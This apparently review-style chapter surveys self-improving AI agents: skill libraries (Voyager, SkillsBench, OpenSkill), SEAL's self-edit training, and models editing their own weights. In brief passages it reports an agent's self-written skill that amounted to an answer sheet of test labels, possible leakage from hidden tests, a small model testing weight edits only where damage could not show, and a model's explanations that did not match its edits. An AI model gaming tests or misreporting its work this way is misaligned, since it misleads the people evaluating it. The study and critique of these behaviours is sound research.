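The robot was still unreliable once it had all 25 skills. The skills succeeded in 96.9% of individual trials on average, but the robot completed the second protocol, which has 31 steps, in only 40% of runs, or 58% when it could retry steps and correct its mistakes. The 40% is close to the 38% expected if each step independently had a 96.9% chance of success. A checklist that records only whether the robot has each skill would not show this unreliability.

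BioAgent gets its requirements from a specific protocol. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a much broader goal, to master the traffic simulator SUMO. Before each task, a "curriculum agent" reads the descriptions of stored skills, an index of stored knowledge and the record of past failures, then identifies a gap and proposes a task to fill it. For example, the memory held several ways to use roadside traffic counts to estimate where drivers were going, but all of them took the positions of the counters as given, so the curriculum agent proposed a study of where to put the counters.

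Over about 80 hours, the collection grew from 5 skills and 10 pages of knowledge to 150 skills and 153 pages. The researchers then gave it to other models and tested them on 40 new tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 38 with the memory and 34 in the same harness without it, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 23 with it and 16 without. GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer with the memory than it did in an ordinary coding harness. Claude Opus 5 had done most of the work of building the memory, so DeepSeek's and Qwen's gains came from one model teaching another. The experiments varied only what was in the memory, so they don't show whether the curriculum agent chose tasks better than someone picking topics from SUMO's manual.

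The curriculum agent also wrongly inferred that SUMO couldn't simulate shared bicycles because it found nothing about them in memory. Another agent tried three times to support versions of this claim, and each time a critic agent rejected the result because SUMO could do what the claim had ruled out. The system saved a page about what SUMO supports and adopted the principle that a topic's absence from memory is not evidence of what the simulator can do. The principle lasted only until the end of the session because SimSkill couldn't save changes to its own working rules.

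### Gaps that a self-test cannot see

In the shared-bicycle episode, running the simulator exposed the error. DiagEvo has no such check during practice, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error can pass their filter if most of the solver's attempts share it.

The diagnostician can then reinforce the error. Suppose most attempts at √(x + 6) = x accept −2, so the pseudo-label is 1. An attempt that correctly rejects −2 now counts as a failure. The diagnostician has instructions to explain how the attempts differ without deciding which is right, so it may record the correct check as a weakness. The proposer would then write more questions to remove it. If the solver came to accept invalid solutions like −2 every time, agreement would be high and the memory would mark the cause as mastered.

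Wei and colleagues checked the solver's majority answers, which served as pseudo-labels, against human-verified answers to 200 questions. After five rounds, 25% of the majority answers were wrong with the full method, compared with 35% without the memory and the runner-up rule. Diagnosis therefore reduced errors overall, even though it could reinforce some of them.

Using a second model as judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In SimSkill, Claude Opus 5 built most of the memory and also judged the final tests. If it got part of the simulator wrong, it could save the mistake as knowledge and later accept answers that repeated it. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge rerun the simulations. They also had GLM-5.2 score some of the harder tasks separately, and its average scores favoured SimSkill as well.

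A test of the final result can catch errors that every earlier check missed. In one BioAgent experiment, 51 runs passed the checks on every step, but 4 of them failed the final inspection.

DiagEvo's 600 labelled questions could serve a similar purpose. If the solver gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, its votes will never reveal the gap, but comparing them with the human answers would. Wei and colleagues used the questions only for tuning and for choosing between versions.

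## SkillsBench and OpenSkill: storing what was learned as written instructions

SimSkill kept its lessons in files that other agents could read later, and no model's weights changed. This way of storing lessons goes back to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote. Many agents can now write instructions for their own later use, but these don't always help. In SkillsBench, a benchmark for such instructions, agents did much better with expert-written ones and worse with their own. OpenSkill came close to the results achieved with expert-written instructions by looking up outside documents and testing its own instructions before using them.

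### Voyager's library of programs

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose its own Minecraft tasks, such as making a stone shovel, and write a program for each. Voyager ran the program and gave GPT-4 any error messages and feedback from the game, such as which materials were missing. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, Voyager revised the program, and after four unsuccessful rounds it moved on to another task.

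Programs that passed went into a library with a short description of each. For a new task, Voyager searched the descriptions and put the five most relevant programs into its prompt, so it could build new programs out of old ones.

To test the library, the researchers emptied Voyager's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly made Voyager faster. Tasks took 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with it and 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's programs.

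### What a skill file contains

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a common format for stored lessons, which the company made an open standard that December. A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, reference documents or templates. As *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) describes, the file starts with a short header that helps agents find the skill, and the instructions follow. For the booking library from the first section, it might read:

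```
---
name: room-booking
description: Use when writing code that books rooms with this library.
---
A booking still occupies the room in its final minute.
After a booking from 9:00 to 10:00, start the next one at 10:01.
Run scripts/check_clashes.py before returning the code.
```

At the start of a session, the agent sees only each skill's name and description, which keeps a large library from filling the prompt. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* calls this progressive disclosure. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the whole file and follows the instructions, running a script or reading a reference document when it needs one.

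Any of these steps can go wrong. The agent may never open a skill because its description is vague, may open it and then ignore it, or may follow instructions that are wrong. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared 138,133 public skill files with the official specification and advice on good practice, and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Many of the files seemed to come from a single task or conversation, although their authors had shared them as reusable.

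### SkillsBench's three arms

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as analysing flood risk or updating a table inside a presentation. Fixed test programs determine whether each attempt passes. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task, first without skills and then with expert-written skills.

Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In the flood task, agents without the skill mostly made up their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the method the US Geological Survey uses and gave the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

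Li and colleagues chose these skills from the top quarter by quality and looked for tasks that a skill would make much easier, but scores still fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Skills written by experts can also do poorly. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored only 10% on new tasks with expert-written skills, less than it did with skills that a model had derived from demonstrations.

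In the third arm of SkillsBench, the agent wrote the skills itself. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. Li and colleagues tested this on three of the 18 combinations:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
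| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Each combination was missing results for 3 to 8 of its 261 attempts, too few to explain the drops.

An earlier version of the study, which used older models, found an average loss of only 1.3 points. In that version, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then tried the task in the same session. Since both the models and the method changed, the larger loss doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

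### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs, mostly on tasks where results differed most between arms, and found three causes. The first was that agents often didn't use the skills. In 10 of 12 audited runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned them while solving the task.

Writing the skills could also interfere with solving the task. Claude Code used one session for writing skills and another for solving the task, and both shared a single attempt. During one task, the writing session produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The attempt ended before the solving session produced an answer.

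The third cause was confident mistakes. One self-written skill included the claim that a 3D scan was in millimetres and a script to convert the units. The model solving the task ran the script without checking it, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the example is weaker evidence because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

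These causes leave much of the drop of more than 11 points on Codex and Gemini CLI unexplained, unless confident mistakes were far more common than the audit suggests. A skill that the agent never opens shouldn't lower the score, and the interference between sessions affected only Claude Code, which had the smallest loss.

The audit also casts doubt on the clearest success, in which Claude Code repaired a web page with its own skill but failed the same task with the expert's. The self-written skill listed the exact faulty components and the labels the test would check, so it was closer to an answer sheet than to a reusable method.

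### How OpenSkill writes and tests a skill

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also had a model write skills for tasks it could see, but gave the model a way to find and check information. OpenSkill starts without example solutions, expert skills or official tests, but it does have a pretrained model, the task with its input files, and access to the web through Google's Gemini models.

The first step is to retrieve outside knowledge. A model reads the task and writes a research question about the tools and methods involved. A filter removes the benchmark's name, so the search is less likely to find the answers. Gemini's research agent then searches the web and writes a background document. For the booking library, this document might include the manual's rule about when the next meeting can start.

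A separate search looks for facts that could serve as tests, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a published example with a known result. The booking manual might contain an example in which the first free slot after a 9:00–10:00 meeting is 10:01.

The agent drafts one to four skills from the background document and uses them on the task. Another session of the model then turns the documented facts into automatic tests. This session has access to the agent's output but not its code or reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

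Suppose a test fails because the output books the next meeting at 10:00. A small Gemini model classifies the cause as either a bug or a knowledge gap, meaning a missing fact. If the skill already contains the rule but its script compares the times incorrectly, the failure is a bug, and the agent corrects the script. If the skill doesn't mention the rule, the system searches for it and adds what it finds to the feedback. The system can run up to three of these extra searches per task.

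The agent revises its skills until they pass every test or it has made three revisions. An agent then uses the final skills in five fresh attempts at the task, and the hidden official tests grade each attempt.

Tests based on documents can catch an error that voting would miss, such as the solver's unanimous mistake about 10:00 in the earlier booking example. But the self-built tests only roughly predicted the official results. Yan and colleagues compared the two on 84 tasks and found that they agreed 60.7% of the time, whereas predicting failure every time would have been right 51% of the time. Of the tasks that passed the self-built tests, 43% failed the official ones, although about half of those came close to passing.

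### Results with and without outside documents

Yan and colleagues tested OpenSkill on SkillsBench with two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table shows the models' average scores with skills from different sources. Skill Creator, Anthropic's tool for writing skills, drafts, tests and revises them without outside documents.

| Source of the skills | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.5% | 25.0% |
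| Self-written in one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Self-written with step-by-step planning | 23.9% | 33.3% |
| Skill Creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Experts | 44.5% | 44.8% |

OpenSkill raised the scores by 18.1 and 17.1 points, almost to the level of the expert-written skills. Skills that the models wrote in one pass lowered the score by 1.6 points for Opus 4.6 and raised it by 7.2 for GPT-5.2. The earlier version of SkillsBench had tested the same two models with a similar method and found the opposite, a gain of 1.4 points for Opus 4.6 and a loss of 5.6 for GPT-5.2. The effect of unchecked skills therefore seems to depend on chance or on details of the set-up.

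The two studies also report different starting scores. Without skills, both models scored 30.6% in the earlier version of SkillsBench, about 5 points higher than in OpenSkill's experiments. Measured from 30.6%, OpenSkill's gains would be about 13 and 11.5 points, which are still large.

### What separates the two outcomes

The main differences are that OpenSkill looks up information and tests its skills on the task before it finishes them. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of each part with Opus 4.6 on SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning problems:

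| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No skill at all | 81.6% |
| Skill without web search or self-built tests | 74.5% |
| Skill with web search only | 80.6% |
| Skill with self-built tests only | 80.8% |
| Skill with both | 82.7% |

A skill based only on the model's own knowledge lowered the score by about 7 points. Adding either web search or tests recovered most of the loss, but only adding both beat having no skill, by 1.1 points. On this benchmark, search and tests mainly kept the skill from lowering the score. When the revision limit was raised to ten, the score fell to 78.0%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the skills had begun to fit the self-built tests too closely.

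OpenSkill didn't repeat this experiment on SkillsBench, where the gains were much larger, but results with Skill Creator provide some indirect evidence. In OpenSkill's comparison, Skill Creator tested and revised its drafts, and scores rose by 9.2 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.2 for GPT-5.2. In the third arm of SkillsBench, agents had the same tool but were told not to solve the task, and their scores fell. Testing a skill before relying on it may explain part of the difference between these two results, though the models also differed. OpenSkill scored 9 to 13 points higher than Skill Creator, and its use of outside documents is a likely reason.

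However, skills may help mostly by showing agents which procedure to follow, rather than by supplying new facts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified how agents benefited from skills. The skill gave the agent a procedure that kept its work on track in 65.7% of cases, and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. In the flood task, for example, the model may have already known the official method but not thought to use it. Much of the benefit would then be elicitation of knowledge the model already had.

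OpenSkill also uses far more time and tokens than the rival methods. Writing the skills takes about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens per task, and unlike the rival methods, OpenSkill could search the web. The study didn't test an agent that used the same search and time to solve the task directly, so it can't show how much of the gain came from writing a skill.

Information from the hidden tests may also leak into OpenSkill's learning. Yan and colleagues say that it learns without any feedback from these tests, but their own audit lists an exception. OpenSkill uses a single pass-or-fail result from the hidden tests when it requests harder self-built ones. This result reveals no answers, but it could indicate that a skill needs more work. The researchers don't report how OpenSkill performs without it.

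### Preparation for one task or a lasting ability

In both studies, the agent read the task before it wrote the skill. In OpenSkill, the agent also practised on the task, with only the official tests hidden. A critic could say that this prepares the agent for one task rather than giving it a lasting ability, like writing notes for an exam after seeing the questions. Yan and colleagues showed that other models could use the finished skills, but those models faced the same tasks.

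*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection with SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks based on code repositories and long documents. In one condition, a model sees both the source material and the task before it writes a skill. In the other, it sees only the source material and writes a library of skills before the tasks are revealed. A separate model, MiniMax-2.5, then attempts the tasks with the skills.

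Zhou and colleagues compared the two conditions on the repository tasks, using GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus to write the skills. Skills written in advance were generally weaker, and some did worse than no skill. This supports the critic, because a writer who doesn't know the task has to guess which details will matter. For example, code from a repository may fail because the skill left out one required package.

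But the skills in SkillGenBench's main results barely helped either. Averaged across the six models that wrote skills, the best of five methods raised pass@3 from 13.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 23.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. The other four lowered both averages. Individual scores were uncertain by about 5 points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Better skills were possible, since the researchers had kept only tasks that a model could pass with a reference skill refined using the test cases.

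A less demanding approach is to let an agent practise on some tasks and then test its finished skills on new tasks of the same kind. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) did this with six methods on six benchmarks. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved scores on the practice tasks. On new tasks, 5 of these 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

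The skills that transferred badly often presented a detail of one task as a rule for all tasks. In one case, an instruction to create a summary file "when required" became an instruction to create one every time. The score rose by 5 points on the practice tasks but fell by 5 on the new ones. Reading a proposed change was a poor way to predict its effect, so Piao and colleagues conclude that each change needs a trial run.

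Other studies also found some lasting benefit. In *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), an agent built a library of skills from 87 phone tasks and then attempted 30 new ones. It solved 22, compared with 12 when it had the same number of tries but no skills. Five of the ten extra successes came on tasks where it reused a stored skill, and the other five on tasks where it wrote a new one.

*SkillGLoW* (2026) tested a finished library without writing anything new. On 60 unseen household tasks in a text-based game, the average success rate of three models rose from 73.9% to 83.9%. On 30 new software tasks, one model's rate rose from 40.0% to 45.6%, a difference of only five successes in 90 attempts. *Learning by Doing* (2026) also reports signs of transfer but calls the overall evidence inconclusive. In one small test, GPT-6 Luna passed 6 of 9 attempts with a skill from another scenario and none without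 skills.

Piao and colleagues propose Generalizable Skill Optimization, a method that combines lasting knowledge with preparation for each task. It keeps only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill and discards the skill afterwards. Practice improves the guide, and a change to the guide is kept only if it fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks.

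This method scored highest on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points over the next-best method. It could also check its answer and retry once, which the other methods couldn't, so the guide may not account for the whole lead. The guide also began as human-written text. To measure how much the system itself had learned, the researchers would need to compare the final guide with that first version on the same new tasks.

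## SEAL and self-edited weights: storing what was learned in the model itself

A lesson stored in a model's weights affects every answer, whereas an agent may never open a skill file. SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, trains a model on notes that the model wrote. This can add new facts to the weights, though later updates weaken earlier ones. In November 2026, researchers also had models change their own weights directly, without training. These edits seem mostly to have helped models finish answers they could already produce.

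### One passage through SEAL

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B and short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model can answer questions about these passages when they are in its prompt, and SEAL is meant to let it answer them after the passages are removed.

The model's notes on a passage are called a self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL restricts it to training data and settings, which a fixed training step then applies.

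Suppose the passage comes from the manual of the booking library and explains that a booking still occupies the room in its final minute. The prompt asks for a list of implications, and the model might write:

- A room with a booking from 9:00 to 10:00 is not free at 10:00.
- The next booking can start at 10:01.
- Two meetings in a row need a gap of one minute.

SEAL trains a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then asks it roughly five questions without showing it either text. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a low-rank adapter. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32, the rank SEAL uses here, contains only 256,000.

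This inner loop stores one passage, and an outer loop teaches the model to write better notes. The model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and SEAL trains three copies of the model on each set because the results vary by chance. If the copies trained on one set answer 3, 4 and 4 of the five questions correctly, an average of 3.7, and no other set averages more than 3, SEAL keeps that set and discards the other four. After 50 passages, it trains the model to produce the 50 best sets, and the next round begins.

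In symbols, the outer loop tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(θ′, questions) ], where θ′ = train(θ, notes)

Here θ is the weights before the update and θ′ is the weights after it. The reward r is 1 for the winning notes and 0 for the rest. SEAL treats each reward as a fixed number, so notes with a reward of 0 drop out of the calculation, leaving ordinary training on the winning notes. Zweiger and colleagues also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization but found the training unstable.

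SEAL learns how to write practice material, but people choose what it studies. SQuAD also supplies the questions and answers used to select the best notes. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still sees the passage. That would remove the need for human-written questions, but if the model misread the passage, the same error could end up in both the notes and the test.

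### What the notes added

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one test, the model learned each passage separately, and in the other, it trained on notes for all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the base model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
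| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Adding the base model's notes raised the score by 6.2 points, and two rounds of the outer loop added another 7.3. In the first test, SEAL outscored notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only about seven questions, too few to show which is better. Its 4.4-point lead in the second test is more convincing.

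Simply changing the prompt worked better than the outer loop. Without reinforcement, the base model scored 49.3% when asked for a "long list" of implications and 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways. Much of what SEAL learned with the original prompt may therefore have been to write more. Reinforcement still raised the scores for the new prompts, to 51.8% and 55.6% respectively.

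In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It decided, for example, whether to practise on rotated copies of the example grids and how fast to adjust its weights. After reinforcement, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. These figures come from only 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with a good training recipe.

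SEAL's rewards take a lot of computation. The Absolute Zero Reasoner can check an answer by running a short program, whereas SEAL has to train and test a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on 50 passages needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 of these trials, which take about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

### Forgetting as updates accumulate

A model that keeps learning must add each update to the last one. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this by updating a model on eight passages in sequence and testing it on all the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* calls this forgetting SEAL's main problem. The individual scores have standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the general decline is more reliable than the change from any one update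 to the next.

SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so nothing discourages an update from overwriting an earlier one. The weights seem to have room for many passages, because training on all 200 together scored only 3.2 points lower than training on each separately. The order of training may matter more than the number of passages. The model keeps returning to every passage when the notes are mixed, but never sees the old notes again when it trains on one passage after another. The researchers suggest penalising losses on earlier tasks, one of several methods for reducing forgetting.

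### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL's model writes the notes, but a training algorithm decides how each weight changes. In a November 2026 experiment, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues did without that algorithm. They had GPT-6 Astra improve a much smaller model by reading its weights and writing code to change them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models the same kind of access to their own weights.

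In each session, the model receives its own graded answers to mathematics problems. It can run Python code on its weights up to 200 times. It can also make up to 20 requests to run the network, either to test an edit or to read the hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next). The software blocks every form of training.

The version with 27 billion weights found that its main problem was not wrong answers. In one session, 80.5% of its answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before they finished, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, first in the late layers, where its edits made the results worse. It then turned to layer 8, averaged the hidden states over 20 answers of each kind and took the difference as a direction, u. Its edit to each of the layer's two output matrices was

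W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This shrinks the part of the layer's output that points along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part was 2.0, it becomes 1.9.

Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). During the session, the gain had been 7.3 points on 39 practice problems, but the model had also used those problems to find the edit, and the session's shorter token limit left more answers unfinished.

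### Eight more sessions, five of them withdrawn

A second protocol added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the session had not been able to read. The model then saw the result and chose whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five of eight sessions, three times because it had found no edit worth keeping and twice after a disappointing result on the reserved problems. It submitted the other three:

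| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Change on held-out problems | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large increase in a timing setting in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Changed the output of layer 63 along one direction | +6.6 | +4.0 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Small increase in the same timing setting in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 | 63.8% |

The last two gains are far too large to be chance. But the check on the reserved problems predicted their size poorly, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on it but very different results on the held-out problems. The shorter token limit in the reserved test may explain part of the difference.

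Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started again from the base weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the rise doesn't show steady self-improvement. The three edits happened to arrive in order of quality. If session 8 had come first, the same rule would have replaced its edit with a worse one.

The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and 90% of its code runs failed. At one point its output described it as a text model without actual weights to change. The 4-billion-weight model kept adding edits even though the edited version solved no problems in any of its 17 tests, and it withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model mostly added random noise to its weights. It tested the edits on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any damage. It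 then submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. Its successes came with a shorter limit, which let it run more tests.

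### Large gains from 16 or 32 numbers

In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model with only 0.8 billion weights improved itself. The harness handled more of the process, so the model didn't have to write Python. The model chose a layer and one or two sets of weights, read some statistics about them, and filled in a form with a block of numbers and an operation, such as adding 2 or multiplying by −0.5. The harness tested each edit on two batches of 128 practice questions and kept it only if the model solved at least three more questions in total and did no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposed the next change.

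The best model from this procedure raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to 61.0% by changing 48 numbers. Another reached 59.9% by changing 32. On the harder MATH500, changing 16 numbers raised accuracy from 7.0% to 24.2%.

These results were selected from 24 runs on each test. In six runs per test that the researchers had picked in advance, gains averaged 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500. These average gains are still large, and they are a better guide to what one run would achieve.

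The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. In the key step towards 61.0%, it multiplied some weights by −1.979, a number it had just read as the average of another set. Its stated reason was to undo a multiplication by that number, which would have required division. Its explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice question. When the weights were listed in layer order, 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer on the list, compared with 2.9% to the same layer when the order was random.

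To test whether the model's choices mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. They did this in an earlier version of the procedure, with the list in random order. On GSM8K, the best random search reached 32.8% and the best self-edited model reached 31.9%. On MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of edits. The researchers did not run this control with the list in layer order, which produced the highest scores, so it is unknown how much the model's choices contributed to them.

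### New knowledge or a released ability

The 16 changed numbers take up 16 bits each, so together they can hold at most 256 bits, about as much as 32 letters of plain text. The choice of which numbers to change adds a little more. That might be enough for a short fact, but it can't hold a method for solving competition mathematics. Most of what the edited model used to solve the problems must already have been in its other weights.

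The unfinished answers also suggest that the gains are mainly elicitation. Before any edit, the 0.8-billion-parameter model failed to finish on about 90% of questions, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, because it often got stuck repeating itself. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edits seem to have broken such loops. Ling and colleagues found that almost every newly correct answer was to a question that the original model had never finished. In Fan and colleagues' best session, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose 6.6 points.

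A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a small fault can hide much of a model's ability. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. The undamaged model, which was told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and limited its extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised the copy's average on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the session had involved only text. Limiting extreme values can't teach a model to understand images, so that ability must have survived the damage.

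In principle, a small edit can still store something new. Older methods insert a single fact by adding a simple pattern to one matrix, though this may change every number in the matrix. They use training to help calculate the pattern. A fair test for new knowledge would resemble SEAL's, with questions that the model could not answer before the edit. The direct-editing experiments tested mathematics, where better use of old knowledge can raise scores just as much.

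### Five generations and two different gains

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) made each accepted edit the starting point for the next. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size as Fan and colleagues' largest. In every generation, the current model answers 500 new mathematics problems and studies its mistakes. Then, in eight separate sessions, it writes eight programs that each build an edit. The system tests all eight edits on the same 500 "gate" problems, which the model never sees during editing. If the best edit improves the score, the system merges it into the weights, and the edited model writes the next set.

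| Generation | Gain on the gate problems | Gate accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 73.95% |
| 1 | +1.20 | 75.15% |
| 2 | +0.50 | 75.65% |
| 3 | +0.10 | 75.75% |
| 4 | +0.70 | 76.45% |
| 5 | No edit accepted | 76.45% |

The total gain on the gate problems was 2.50 points. On another 500 problems that had no influence on the choice of edits, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. This held-out gain is about 40% smaller and is the better estimate of the improvement.

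A gap like this is likely whenever a system keeps the best of several candidates. Suppose eight edits have no effect, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 0.5 points. The highest of the eight scores will then be about 0.7 points too high on average, and the system will usually accept that edit as an improvement. Hiding the gate problems from the model doesn't prevent this, because choosing the highest score favours lucky results. The third edit won by only two correct answers out of 2,000, so it could easily have been useless.

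The effect matters less when the real improvement is large. In Self-WSP, the key edit raised the number of correct practice answers from 32 to 165 out of 256, and most of that gain carried over to the test. But small gains in the same system were often misleading. With the list in random order, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions.

The held-out gain in Zhang and Li's experiment is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, so it is also somewhat uncertain. The model's pass@4 score rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, but four attempts are too few to show a new ability.

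The experiment does not show that the model became better at editing itself, which recursive self-improvement would require. The later gains were all smaller than the first. Ling and colleagues tested this more directly by having the original model propose every edit while only the problem-solving copy changed. On average, this worked about as well as having the edited model propose them.

### Weights compared with skill files

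A person can read a skill file and spot a wrong rule about 10:00. SEAL's notes are just as readable, but the adapter trained on them is a mass of numbers, and a reader can't tell from the notes which facts the model absorbed. Direct edits are easier to inspect because each one is a short program. But a reader can't predict what a model will do differently from knowing that it removed 5% of a direction in layer 8, and the model's own explanation may be worthless, as the chair example shows. As with skill files, a trial run is the only way to see the effect.

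Either kind of change is easy to reverse at first. A user can delete a skill file, remove an adapter or go back to a saved copy of the weights. Fan and colleagues compare undoing an edit to taking back a commit, a saved change in a software project. Removing an earlier edit while keeping later ones is harder. Zhang and Li's second edit was chosen for a model that already contained the first, so removing only the first would leave an untested combination.

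Skill files can move between models, as Claude Code's robot instructions did, but an adapter or a direct edit works only in the model it was made for. A given direction may have different functions in two models, even if their matrices are the same size. SEAL's notes can move between models because they are text. Qwen learned from GPT-4.1's notes almost as well as from its own, so a developer could keep the notes and train each new model on them.

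The greatest disadvantage of storing lessons in weights is interference with other tasks. A weight edit takes up no space in the prompt, but it affects every task, whereas an unopened skill file affects the agent's other work only through its short description in the prompt. Fan and colleagues' best edit changed a setting in 48 layers and, by the model's own account, made those layers forget earlier text faster. That helped the model escape from loops in mathematics, but it could also make the model worse at recalling a detail from the start of a long document. The researchers tested this edit only on mathematics.

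## The Qwen random-reward experiments: gains that did not come from the reward

Most researchers who built self-teaching loops for language models tested them on Alibaba's Qwen models, but one Qwen model gets much better at a standard mathematics test even when its rewards are random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, with a series of increasingly poor rewards. If a meaningless reward can produce most of a gain, a higher score after a model practises on problems it set itself is weak evidence that the practice taught it anything.

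### Six rewards for the same model

The main test was MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. The table shows how much it gained from 300 steps of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with each reward.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | it is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
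| One example | it is right, but there is only one practice problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | it matches a wrong answer that won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

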